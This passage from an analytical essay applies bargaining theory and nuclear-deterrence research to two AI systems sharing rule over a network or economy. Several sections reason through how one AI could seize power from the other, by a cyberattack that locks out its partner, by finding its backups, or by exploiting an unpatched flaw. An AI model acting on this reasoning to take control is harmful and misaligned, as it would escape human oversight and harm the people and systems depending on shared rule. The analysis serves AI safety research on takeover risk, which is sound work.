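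Co-rulers need much less than that, since an AI system that wants its partner's half of a network has only one opponent. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, includes an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output. Against one partner of equal size, a tenfold advantage might be enough. It would win 91 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 99 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 2.

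Christiano also thought that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that others would be more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets by force than to let the firm take theirs. Co-rulers lack that protection because there is no higher authority to confiscate their assets. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability, especially unexpected ones, could give one party a decisive advantage.

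### From faster research to seizure

In this argument, one party first automates AI research, so that each improvement speeds up the next. It uses the results to build new weapons, or an economy that can outproduce its rival many times over. It then finds a way to stop the rival from retaliating. Finally, it seizes the stake or demands it.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* collects the main reasons for believing the early steps. Chips and algorithms may still improve by many orders of magnitude, so a small initial lead could grow quickly once research is automated. The leader could also widen the gap by using its AI to interfere with the rival's research. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the result to be "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". On the third step, AI Frontiers' *Why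 Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* suggests that superhuman cyberattacks might neutralise nuclear deterrents. The argument depends most on this step, because a rival that can still retaliate may deter even an attacker that is sure to win.

Methods of gaining such an advantage differ in how much warning they give. pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes asking of any such method what materials it needs, how long the attacker must control the AI and how others could counter it. An industrial build-up needs factories, which take time to build and are hard to hide, whereas a cyberweapon needs only a computer, and AI systems that share a network already have many. A cyberattack is therefore the more likely way for one AI co-ruler to seize power suddenly from another. An industrial build-up would give the other AI time to respond,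 but also a reason to attack before the build-up was complete.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, predicts that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, and will therefore use force to stop it. Superintelligence here means AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. A threatened power might launch cyberattacks on the rival's data centres, or bomb them and their power supply. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

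Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States leading and China as its rival. The first is that China would expect to be almost powerless if the United States alone had superintelligence, which Delaney considers about 70 per cent likely. The second is that China, if it expected this, would carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (60 per cent). The third is that the United States, if both of these held, would back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that such threats or attacks would hold back a lone American superintelligence. The figures are one analyst's judgements, but someone who finds each claim likely can still doubt the conclusion.

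A second-strike capability deters an attack by threatening retaliation afterwards, whereas sabotage prevents the leader from becoming strong enough to attack, so a rival must notice the danger in time. Delaney points out that if AI progress is too fast, the rival may miss it, and if it is too slow, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage. Sabotage has its best chance in between, when progress takes months or years. Even then, the rival has no clear point at which to act, because the leader can enlarge its training runs gradually, with no single step that obviously justifies sabotage.

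The argument is about states and applies only partly to AI systems. Two systems that run the same data centres could presumably watch each other's training runs more closely than governments can, and interrupt them more easily. But the access that lets one system sabotage the other's training could also let it disable the other altogether. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might choose not to give data centres the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening inside and sabotage the work if necessary. If AI systems that share rule adopted that policy, it would help prevent either from pulling ahead, but it would also make a first strike by either more likely to succeed.

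### A lead and a first move between equals

Most published arguments that a sudden seizure is feasible start from a gap in capability. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage to the first state that develops it. *Situational Awareness* says that every month of lead will matter. Delaney writes that "the gap in capabilities is what counts", and that China would be unlikely to lose its power if its AI always stayed nearly as good as America's.

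Two AI co-rulers could be in danger from each other even if they are equally capable. Suppose A and B run copies of the same model, have the same number of machines and can each revoke the other's network access. Whichever sends the command first locks the other out. The first-strike advantage could then be as large as in the fourth case of the first table, where no division of the stake is stable.

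If both systems improve at the same rate, they get better at defending as well as attacking, so faster research by itself may increase or reduce the reward for striking first. The published arguments show how one party might outgrow another. Applying them to equals would also require evidence that advanced AI helps whoever strikes first more than it helps the victim survive and respond.

The two situations also call for different remedies. Sharing research would prevent a lead, but it would not stop the command that locks out a partner. Threatening sabotage would be of little use in that case either, because nobody is pulling ahead.

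The closest historical example of a decisive lead is the American monopoly on atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes it as a chance to become an unchallengeable world government, which the United States did not take. By 1953, according to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, preventive war had become impossible because the Soviet Union could retaliate effectively. That post suggests that American leaders held back because killing millions of people without a claim of self-defence would have been politically unacceptable.

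The American nuclear lead may also never have been decisive. One participant in KatjaGrace's discussion doubted that a few bombs would have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing much of its army and industry in 1941–42. Another argued that the United States would have refused even a 50 per cent chance of world dominance if the alternative was destruction, but that an AI system without moral scruples or risk aversion might accept it. American restraint is weak evidence about what AI systems would do, since we don't know how much of it came from conscience, caution or a shortage of bombs.

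### Why rapid shifts of power break bargains

A growing lead can provoke a preventive attack before it becomes decisive. Powell gives a general condition for when this happens. Let M_A(t) be what A could secure by fighting in period t, counting all later periods, and let M_B(t) be the same for B. Let T be the value of the whole stake over the same time, and δ the weight that each party gives to the next period relative to the present one. If A is the party growing stronger, bargaining fails when

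δM_A(t+1) − M_A(t) > T − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)].

If the amount A can secure by fighting grows by more than A and B save by keeping the peace, A cannot credibly promise B enough to stop B from attacking now.

Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war, war would permanently destroy 20 per cent of the stake, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. A is about to complete an upgrade that will raise its chance of winning to 90 per cent. If B attacks now, it expects an average of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 of the stake per period. If B waits, A will be able to demand at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, leaving B no more than 0.28. Even if A let B have the entire stake until the upgrade was complete, B would average at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.28 = 0.35, so B attacks now.

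If A's chance rose by the same amount but in equal steps over four periods, the two could avoid war. A could let B have the whole stake for four periods and take 0.72 from then on. This would be worth 0.53 to B and 0.47 to A, while each expects only 0.40 from fighting at the start. Neither would gain by attacking later in the four periods. The final balance of power is the same in both examples, but the slower change gives A time to compensate B.

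If the parties are very patient and war destroys a fraction d of the stake, bargaining fails when the shift in the chance of winning exceeds d/(1 − d). The same threshold applies to a first-strike advantage, which Powell treats as another shift in power.

| Share of the stake that war destroys | Largest shift the parties can survive |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.43 |
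| 40% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1.00 |

If two co-rulers start with even chances of winning a war, pulling ahead can raise one side's chance by at most 0.5. The prospect of a war that would destroy more than a third of the stake is therefore enough to prevent an attack over such a shift. A first-strike advantage can be close to 1, so deterring an attack may require the prospect of a war that would destroy half of the stake. By this measure, war is harder to deter when the first mover wins than when one of two initially equal parties pulls ahead.

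Fast AI progress could turn a short lead into a large advantage in power. Suppose A is one month ahead of B. If their capabilities double every year, A is about 6 per cent more capable, but if they double every month, A is twice as capable. If capability counts as fighting effort and decisiveness is 3, A's chance of winning is 54 per cent in the slow case and 89 per cent in the fast one. The example assumes that B cannot catch up by copying A. Delaney notes that a large lead may never appear if the party behind can keep stealing the leader's models. Copying might be even easier for co-rulers on a shared network.

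A concession can also cause a sudden shift in power. In another model Powell discusses, states bargain over territory that affects their strength. They avoid war if small concessions have small effects, but may fight over a ridge or mountain pass whose loss would sharply change their chances of winning. If war destroys 20 per cent of the stake, the probability of winning has to change by at least 0.25 to guarantee a war. Powell considers jumps that large less plausible for territory. They may be more plausible for computing power if a system can automate its own research once it has a certain amount. Co-rulers might then bargain easily over most of their machines but fight over the last few needed to reach that amount.

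Powell also describes a reason to attack that requires neither a shift in power nor a first-strike advantage. Guarding against a rival requires spending in every period, and winning a war ends that spending. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. Suppose A holds half of the stake and spends 0.15 on defence in every period, which leaves it 0.35. A war that A wins half the time, and that destroys 20 per cent of the stake, is worth 0.40 to A, so A would attack even if it believed its defences would always hold. A technology that made defence much more expensive could therefore endanger shared rule even if striking first gave no advantage.

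### How certain an attacker must be

An attacker can rarely be certain of destroying every means of retaliation. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula for how valuable the prize must be to justify the risk. It describes two nuclear powers. Attacking costs I. With probability π, the strike disarms the victim and the attacker gains a prize worth V. Otherwise the victim retaliates and does damage D. The attacker therefore expects

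πV − (1 − π)D − I.

If the attacker waits, the status quo continues, which counts as zero. Setting the expression to zero gives the smallest prize worth attacking for:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

The table uses a damage of 100 and an attack cost of 1.

| Chance of a disarming strike (π) | Smallest prize worth attacking for (V*) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 102 |
| 0.80 | 26.3 |
| 0.90 | 12.2 |
| 0.95 | 6.3 |
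| 0.99 | 2.0 |

The threshold falls quickly as π rises, so most of the deterrent disappears before the attacker is certain of success. When π is 0.99, doubling the damage from retaliation raises the threshold only from 2.0 to 3.0. Lowering π to 0.95 instead raises it to 6.3. A co-ruler that fears such a strike would therefore gain more from adding one well-hidden means of retaliation than from doubling the number its partner can already find.

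For co-rulers, the prize is only the partner's part of the stake, and an attacker that fails may also lose its own part. If it does, and the two parts are equal, the threshold becomes (I + (1 − π)D)/(2π − 1). At a π of 0.95 this is 6.7 instead of 6.3, so the change makes little difference to a confident attacker. At 0.5, no prize is large enough to justify an attack. Fear that the partner may strike first lowers the threshold.

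The decision also depends on the attacker's estimate of π. An AI system that put π at 0.99 would attack for a prize of 2, but if π were actually 0.90, it should have required a prize of 12.2. The system might have tested its weapon against a copy of its partner's defences, but it could not easily test the weapon against defences it did not know about.

### Whether an AI race allows a second strike

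Tan contrasts the nuclear formula with the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. In that race, he writes, "there is no credible threat of a second strike". π is now the chance that the first AGI is aligned, meaning it pursues the goals its developers intended. If it is misaligned, both competitors suffer the damage D. If it is aligned, the party that deployed it takes most of the prize and the other receives a share S.

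The leader expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower expects SπV − (1 − π)D. The expected damage is the same for both and cancels out when a party compares leading with following. It prefers to lead once the prize exceeds

V = I/((1 − 2S)π).

If S is 0, π is 0.5 and I is 1, each party will rush to deploy for any prize above 2, no matter how much damage a failure would do. If a failure would do 100 in damage, deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds 102. Tan calls the range of prizes between 2 and 102 the suicide region, because the parties deploy there even though they expect a net loss.

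This result depends on what a party expects if it waits. Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy. If neither would deploy, waiting would be worth zero and the threshold would return to 102. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find restraint stable in a model of the period before a race, provided that the harm from misalignment exceeds the benefit of moving first. Co-rulers at peace can expect the peace to continue, so the nuclear formula fits them better until one becomes convinced the other is about to act.

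A party has more reason to go first if it believes it is the safer of the two. In Tan's model, suppose one party thinks its own AGI has a 60 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 50 per cent, and a misaligned AGI would cause damage of 100. The party then gains 10 by preventing its rival from going first. This exceeds the cost of deployment, so the party would go first even if the prize were worthless. Two AI systems that each thought the other's goals would ruin the stake would have a similar motive.

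Better monitoring helps only for a time. Tan expects that each party could take more care if it had reliable evidence that its rival was progressing slowly, but that the party behind would rush out an unsafe system if it saw evidence of a coming breakthrough. A promise to share the prize would reduce this pressure, and if the split were equal, no prize would be large enough to make leading worthwhile. But this is again a commitment problem, because the winner would have to keep the promise after gaining the power to break it.

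Tan assumes that there will be no second strike, rather than deriving this from the model. His reason is that the first AGI will dominate every field and leave the follower with almost nothing. The game also ends at deployment, so the follower never gets a turn to retaliate. Delaney gives the survival of some nuclear weapons as a reason to doubt that even early superintelligence would bring such dominance.

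We can allow for this by assuming that, after a successful deployment, the follower retaliates with probability r and does damage R to the leader alone. This damage does not cancel out, because the follower does not suffer it. With S at 0, the threshold becomes I/π + rR. If π is 0.5, I is 1 and R is 100, even a one-in-ten chance of retaliation raises the threshold from 2 to 12.

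## The case that the victim could still retaliate

Even a small chance of retaliation can make an attack too risky to be worthwhile, so the case for a sudden seizure depends on AI removing that chance almost completely. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, doubt that it will. They argued this in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025) and expanded on it in an interview with 80,000 Hours that November.

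Winter-Levy and Lalwani write about states with nuclear weapons, and mostly about whether the United States could disarm Russia or China. An attacker has three ways to escape retaliation. It can destroy all of its rival's weapons (a "splendid first strike"), disable the networks that would carry the order to respond, or shoot down the missiles that the rival launches. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could help with each of these, and that a state which succeeded would have unmatched power to coerce others. Until a state succeeds, they expect a lead in AI to give it much less than dominance. The American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington struggles to get either to do what it wants. In Fearon's model, too, even a much weaker party can keep a large share of the stake when an attack would bring ruinous retaliation.

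### Destroying everything at once

Russia and China keep nuclear missiles in silos, on submarines and on trucks that drive between hiding places. An attacker that found every submarine would still have to find and destroy the trucks. It would also have to hit all of these targets at almost the same time, while the victim tried to hide them.

Each type of weapon that an attacker must destroy therefore adds to the chance of failure. Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying all the silos, and the same chance for the trucks and for the submarines. If the three outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying everything is only 86 per cent. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* adds that collective defence treaties such as NATO's may force an attacker to disarm several countries at once.

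An attacker could target the command network instead of searching for hidden weapons, and Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken a nuclear force. But he suggests that it might only give the attacker more time to find the submarines and trucks. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, and some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. Cutting off a country's leaders may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may contain an order to retaliate, and the commander opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union reportedly had a system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to ensure a response after its leaders were dead.

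### A strike that is 95 per cent effective

80,000 Hours' summary of the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026) gives the example of a country whose AI makes a first strike 95 per cent effective. The surviving 5 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do vast damage to the United States.

Suppose the victim has 300 missiles, the number the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, used in a similar example. If each missile has a 5 per cent chance of surviving, 15 survive on average. If those chances are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.95^300, or about one in five million. The table shows how accurate the attacker would need to be.

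| Chance of destroying each missile | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 0.00002% |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each missile's survival is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that the attacker finds all 300 with a single algorithm, which either works perfectly or misses everything. If it works 19 times in 20, the strike still destroys 95 per cent of the missiles on average, but the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of facing no retaliation. By Tan's formula, a fairly small prize could justify that risk. We can therefore infer little about deterrence from the percentage of weapons a strike destroys unless we also know whether the weapons would be lost together.

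Submarines are an intermediate case, because all the weapons on board survive or sink together. Winter-Levy notes that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, and that a single escape would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory. If the victim had five submarines at sea and the attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of sinking each, there would be a 23 per cent chance that at least one escaped.

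Strategists disagree about how much it matters that the attacker has cut the victim's surviving weapons from 300 to 15. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think the relative size of the surviving forces hardly matters, since even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. Rodriguez found the case for damage limitation fairly persuasive, and said an attack by five weapons would be extremely different from one by 300.

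The disagreement matters a great deal in the bargaining model. Suppose an attacker would lose 0.9 of the stake to retaliation by all 300 missiles, each side can destroy 95 per cent of the other's missiles in a first strike, and war causes no other losses. If damage is proportional to the number of missiles, the 15 survivors would cause the attacker a loss of 0.045. The combined loss for the two sides is then 0.09, too small to offset even the modest first-strike advantage of 0.2 used earlier. But the first missiles would probably hit the largest cities. If 15 could do half as much damage as 300, the loss would be 0.45 for each side and 0.9 combined, enough to outweigh even the large first-strike advantage of 0.8.

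Missiles that survive a first strike also have to get past the attacker's missile defences. Lalwani says that American defences would probably stop a lone missile but would do much worse against a barrage. A strike that left only 15 of 300 missiles would give the defences far fewer to stop, so judging the strike and the defences separately may understate what they could do together. The defences would still have to be very good, because interceptors that stopped each missile 90 per cent of the time would stop all 15 only about one time in five.

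### A plan that nobody can rehearse

An attacker cannot try out a strike on the real target. If it tested malware on a rival's nuclear command network, the rival might take the test for the start of a war. The attacker could build a replica, but Winter-Levy points out that a simulation is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the network, and states keep these networks secret. The attacker also cannot rehearse destroying every submarine.

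Running more simulations doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an attacker simulates 10,000 strikes and all of them succeed. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival has a hidden reserve that is missing from the simulation and would survive a strike, the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation is at most 90 per cent. Lalwani similarly argues that an AI claiming to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon could be certain of this only if it were also certain that it had seen through every decoy and deception. She doubts that a president would accept the claim without question, or would launch a first strike even after accepting it.

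The 80,000 Hours summary goes further and states that most leaders would not attempt such a strike without complete certainty. This is a judgement about how leaders behave and doesn't follow from weighing gains against losses, since a large enough prize can justify an attack that might fail. Leaders might be more careful than that calculation suggests because, as Winter-Levy points out, they know what nuclear war would look like but have a much vaguer idea of what losing an AI race would mean.

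The political scientist Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also thinks uncertainty could make leaders more cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he argues that many warnings about AI and nuclear war assume states will behave worse than they usually do. Armed forces want systems that work, and the difficulty of validating AI already slows its adoption by the American military. Leaders also like to keep control over escalation. A strike on mobile missiles would be risky even with excellent tracking, because the trucks carrying them may move before the attacker can pass on their locations and reach them.

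But Horowitz does not expect leaders to be cautious at every stage. When a technology is new, people often overrate it and stop looking for its mistakes. He cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events it failed to flag and followed its bad advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. After a technology disappoints its users, they may trust it too little until experience brings their expectations into line with its performance.

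Horowitz considers the early period the most dangerous. During it, a government might believe AI surveillance had given it an advantage and take risks in a crisis. Uncertainty therefore restrains an attacker only if the attacker knows how uncertain it should be. His article deals with AI built for particular tasks rather than AGI, and he says militaries have so far used too little AI in nuclear systems for evidence to settle the question.

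### Countermeasures and slow adoption

States that fear for their weapons will try to protect them, and many of the methods are cheap and simple. A state can cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers, drive the real ones faster or have them transmit fewer signals. Winter-Levy stresses that a country doesn't need AI as good as its rival's to do any of this.

AI could also help the side that is hiding. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that AI could splice fake images into satellite feeds or steer underwater drones that imitate submarines. According to the article, any lead in this contest would probably be brief and hard to assess while it lasts. That might discourage a first strike, though it might also encourage an arms race.

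Evidence from the Cold War partly supports both sides of this argument. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people commonly acknowledge. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, and the Soviet Union was slow to respond. A window of vulnerability can therefore last for years. But Winter-Levy notes that the advantage never came close to allowing a splendid first strike.

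More extreme countermeasures could protect a deterrent while making the world more dangerous. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that a threatened state might let more people order a launch, or rig its weapons to fire automatically unless someone regularly sent a coded message to stop them. It might also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. All of these would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Winter-Levy and Lalwani share this worry, even though they think deterrence will probably survive.

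Their last argument is that even if a laboratory made a breakthrough overnight, the attacking state would still have to test the new capability, write doctrine for using it and fit it into a large military bureaucracy. Horowitz gives the example of the American Civil War. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature when it began, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders they knew, even though being at war gave them a strong reason to adopt better weapons. The delay probably hurt their army's performance.

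### The American monopoly as evidence of restraint

Winter-Levy takes American restraint during the nuclear monopoly of the late 1940s as evidence that ethical, political and international norms can stop a state from using all the power it has. American leaders expected the public to reject an unprovoked attack, and they did not want to start another war or appear as the aggressor.

An AI system might lack most of these motives. It would have no voters to answer to unless people still controlled it. A reputation as an aggressor would matter only if some other party could punish the system for it, and two co-rulers with nobody above or beside them have no such party. The wish to avoid another war is more likely to carry over, because any co-ruler may dislike the damage that fighting does to the stake. Developers could also train a system to refuse unprovoked attacks, but American leaders were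 restrained by something different.

The American nuclear monopoly was also an easier test of restraint than AI co-rulers would face. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons, so the United States could wait without risking a disarming nuclear strike. American restraint is therefore some evidence about preventive attack but very little about preemptive attack. Two equally capable AI systems could have reason to fear a first strike from the start.

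Winter-Levy and Lalwani also cite America's defeat by the Taliban, despite its overwhelming technological superiority, to show that better weapons do not guarantee political control. If AI systems share control of an economy full of people, a system that seized it might have trouble making those people cooperate. The example is less relevant if the systems share only computers, because there would be no population to resist.

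### A window before anyone adapts

The hardest objection to answer is that this adaptation takes time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that rivals could protect their arsenals in the past because technology advanced slowly enough. If the United States automated military research, it might pull years, decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals before they could respond. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, likewise thinks a large lead in AI could undermine mutual assured destruction. He considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most technically feasible kind, because most of a country's arsenal is then in known places.

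Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede much of this. In their article, they accept that fully automated AI research could bring a sudden jump in capability and threaten deterrence in ways nobody can yet predict. In the interview, Lalwani says a very fast takeoff could change the calculation, and Winter-Levy says what matters is whether AI advantages arrive faster than other states can adapt. Horowitz similarly expects greater danger to second-strike forces if AI and related technologies improve faster than most experts assume.

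Relative speed matters more than speed alone. Suppose A makes a breakthrough and needs *a* months to turn it into a usable weapon, while B needs *n* months to notice and another *r* months to protect itself. A then has *n* + *r* − *a* months in which to attack, if that number is positive. If *a* is 18 and both *n* and *r* are 12, the window lasts six months. If B noticed immediately, it would be safe six months before A was ready. If all three periods were a tenth as long, the window would still last about 18 days.

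Slow adoption therefore protects the victim, B, only when it delays the attacker, A, more than it delays B. The kind of bureaucracy that makes A's air force slow to use a new tracking system may also make B's army slow to hide its trucks. Fast AI progress is most dangerous when it shortens A's preparations without shortening B's, as it might if A needed only new software while B had to dig tunnels.

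B's delay in noticing could be the largest part of the window. Winter-Levy acknowledges that if AI suddenly improved a state's analysis of intelligence it already collected, its rivals might not know that anything had changed. A network of ocean sensors or a large missile defence system would be far more visible. The Modern War Institute article notes that American weather planes detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles, and that some senior officials still doubted the result. According to the article, the first deployment of a superintelligence would probably not produce an equally clear sign.

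Winter-Levy thinks political and institutional restraints would outlast the technical ones even in a very fast takeoff, though he says nobody can know for how long. An attacker that acted within a short window would also have had little time to test its new weapon, so it should be especially unsure of success. But Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much during this same period.

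### Which arguments apply to AI co-rulers

Organisational delay is the weakest of these restraints for AI systems. A system that finds a flaw in the software protecting its partner's machines doesn't need to train crews or get a budget approved. In the formula above, *a* could be close to zero, so A's window would last almost as long as B took to notice and repair the flaw. B could also repair software quickly, but only after it knew that something was wrong. A would still face some delay if it needed to build hardware or rely on human staff.

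Whether A needs to destroy everything at once depends on what B has. Nuclear forces are hard to eliminate because they are numerous, scattered and different from one another. Two AI systems that share software and credentials could be like the 300 missiles that one algorithm finds all together. Suppose B keeps 20 offline backups and A has a 95 per cent chance of finding each. If these chances are independent, at least one backup survives 64 per cent of the time. If B stores them all with one company, A may find all of them or none. A surviving backup deters A only if it can seriously harm something A values.

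The amount of harm needed to deter an attack may also differ between people and AI systems. Winter-Levy describes unacceptable damage as a political question that depends on leaders, their psychology and what is at stake. A president might refuse to risk even one city, while an AI system that simply added up its gains and losses might accept losing a tenth of its machines to gain the other half of the network.

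Even a secure ability to retaliate would protect only what an AI system would fight a ruinous war to keep. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. A co-ruler could likewise take its partner's machines a few at a time, and only the threat of retaliation on the same small scale could deter it.

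Uncertainty about an untested strike seems the most likely of these restraints to carry over, since even a system that could study a copy of its partner in detail might miss a hidden defence. This uncertainty would hold A back only if A recognised that it might have missed something and cared about what B could do if the strike failed. It would deter A much less if A believed that B was about to attack.

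## The case that a bargain can hold even when striking first pays

If A believes that B is about to attack, A may strike first even though it would have preferred peace. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Some political scientists doubt that an advantage in striking first is enough to cause a war. If they are right, AI systems that share control might keep the peace even where attacking is much better than being attacked.

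### How much fear it takes

*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) treats resistance to this fear as a more demanding test of nuclear forces than deterrence. It compares how a side would fare by striking first with how it would fare by waiting and risking an enemy strike. Forces pass the test if neither side thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis.

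The bargaining model shows why the test is harder to pass. Suppose A and B each hold half of the stake, and each has an even chance of winning if both attack at once. The table compares two arrangements in which A prefers peace as long as it expects B to keep the peace. In the first, a side that attacks first wins 60 per cent of the time, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.15. In the second, those figures are 90 per cent and 0.45.

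| What happens | Value to A, modest advantage | Value to A, large advantage and costlier war |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only A attacks | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Both attack | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Only B attacks | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| Chance of an attack by B above which A attacks | 33% | 11% |

The same shares are stable under both arrangements, but with the large advantage, A attacks once it believes there is an 11 per cent chance that B will. The prospect of a more damaging war therefore protects the bargain less in a crisis than when both sides are calm.

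Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, argues that this kind of reasoning focuses too narrowly on the first-strike advantage, which is only one of several factors whose interaction decides the outcome. He accepts that a preemptive strike can seem the least of evils even when terrible retaliation is certain. But he also studies games that are completely stable even though striking first has an advantage, and he identifies four general conditions that together ensure stability.

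In the example above, a frightened party may do better if it can offer a concession instead of only attacking or waiting. Suppose A sees a 50 per cent chance that B will attack. With the modest advantage, attacking is worth 0.40 to A and waiting is worth 0.375. If A could calm B by giving up 0.04 of the stake, A would keep 0.46, more than it would expect from attacking or waiting. The offer would have to convince B, and it should not include machines that B could use in a later attack.

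Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, find something similar in a model of two states that decide at the same moment whether to attack. When offense has the advantage but attacking a peaceful neighbour does not pay, the game has two equilibria: either both sides attack because each expects the other to, or both stay at peace and are better off. A first-strike advantage makes war possible in this model, but whether it happens depends on what the two sides expect of each other.

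### The dispute over 1914

The First World War is the standard example of a war caused by offensive advantages. European leaders believed that attacking was stronger than defending, and once the crisis of July 1914 began, they had reason to fear acting too late. Fearon objects that scholars have used this one war as both the main source and the main test of the hypothesis that offensive advantages cause war. He also finds the usual arguments incomplete, because they explain why leaders might value an attack more highly but seldom why those leaders could not find a bargain that both sides preferred to fighting. These arguments also usually overlook that leaders who recognise the danger may take precautions, such as forming stronger alliances.

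Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, defends the older view. He argues that a surprise attack that shifts the ratio of forces is worth more when conquest is easy. Suppose a strike turns a side that was outnumbered two to one into one with a two-to-one lead. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win, neither side can conquer the other before or after the strike. If an attacker needs only one and a half times as many, the side that struck could have been conquered before and can now conquer its rival. Van Evera surveys Europe since 1789 and finds that war was loosely associated with how easy conquest was, and tightly associated with how easy leaders thought it was. Great-power war was rare between 1815 and 1856 and between 1871 and 1890, when defenders had the advantage. It was common between 1890 and 1918, when defenders were strong but leaders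 believed conquest was easy.

In Van Evera's last period, the European great powers did not fight one another until 1914, though by then they had believed for more than two decades that attackers had the advantage. That belief alone therefore cannot explain why the war started when it did. His supporters could reply that a first-strike advantage becomes dangerous only when a crisis makes war seem likely, as the table above implies. But German leaders also feared Russia's growing strength, and that preventive motive is hard to separate from the fear of being struck first.

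Fearon also criticized Van Evera's earlier work for counting alliances and the readiness of outside powers to intervene as part of the balance between offense and defense. If diplomacy that discourages war counts as a defensive advantage, Fearon argues, the claim that defensive advantages prevent war is nearly true by definition. The wars of 1859 to 1870 illustrate the problem. By Van Evera's own account, military changes in those years helped both attackers and defenders, while Britain and Russia largely stopped opposing conquest on the continent. France, Sardinia and Prussia then took what they wanted from neighbours whom nobody came to help, so these wars are better evidence about the effect of absent outsiders than about the effect of weapons.

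That reading is not reassuring for two AI systems that share control, since they have no outsiders to restrain them. The finding about beliefs is not reassuring either. Bressler and colleagues list wars that the attackers expected to win quickly but that became long contests of attrition, including Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592 and Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, and an AI system might make the same mistake. Overall, the historical evidence suggests that first-strike advantages make a crisis more dangerous, but gives little support to the claim that they are enough to cause a war by themselves.

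### When easier conquest leaves the average state better off

Bressler and colleagues model two equal states that choose in each period how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. They find that welfare first falls and then rises as offense gets stronger, which challenges most writers' assumption that more offensive advantage is always worse.

An attacker with arms *a* beats a defender with arms *d* with probability

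ea / (ea + d).

The number *e* is the attacker's edge. If *e* is 3, a defender needs three times the attacker's arms for an even chance of winning. To see the U-shape, suppose each state has an income of 1 per period and the two share an issue worth 0.2. The winner of a war takes the whole issue, gains 0.6 per period from the loser's territory and loses 0.1 per period to war damage, while the loser gets nothing from then on. Both value the next period half as much as the present one. The table gives the results.

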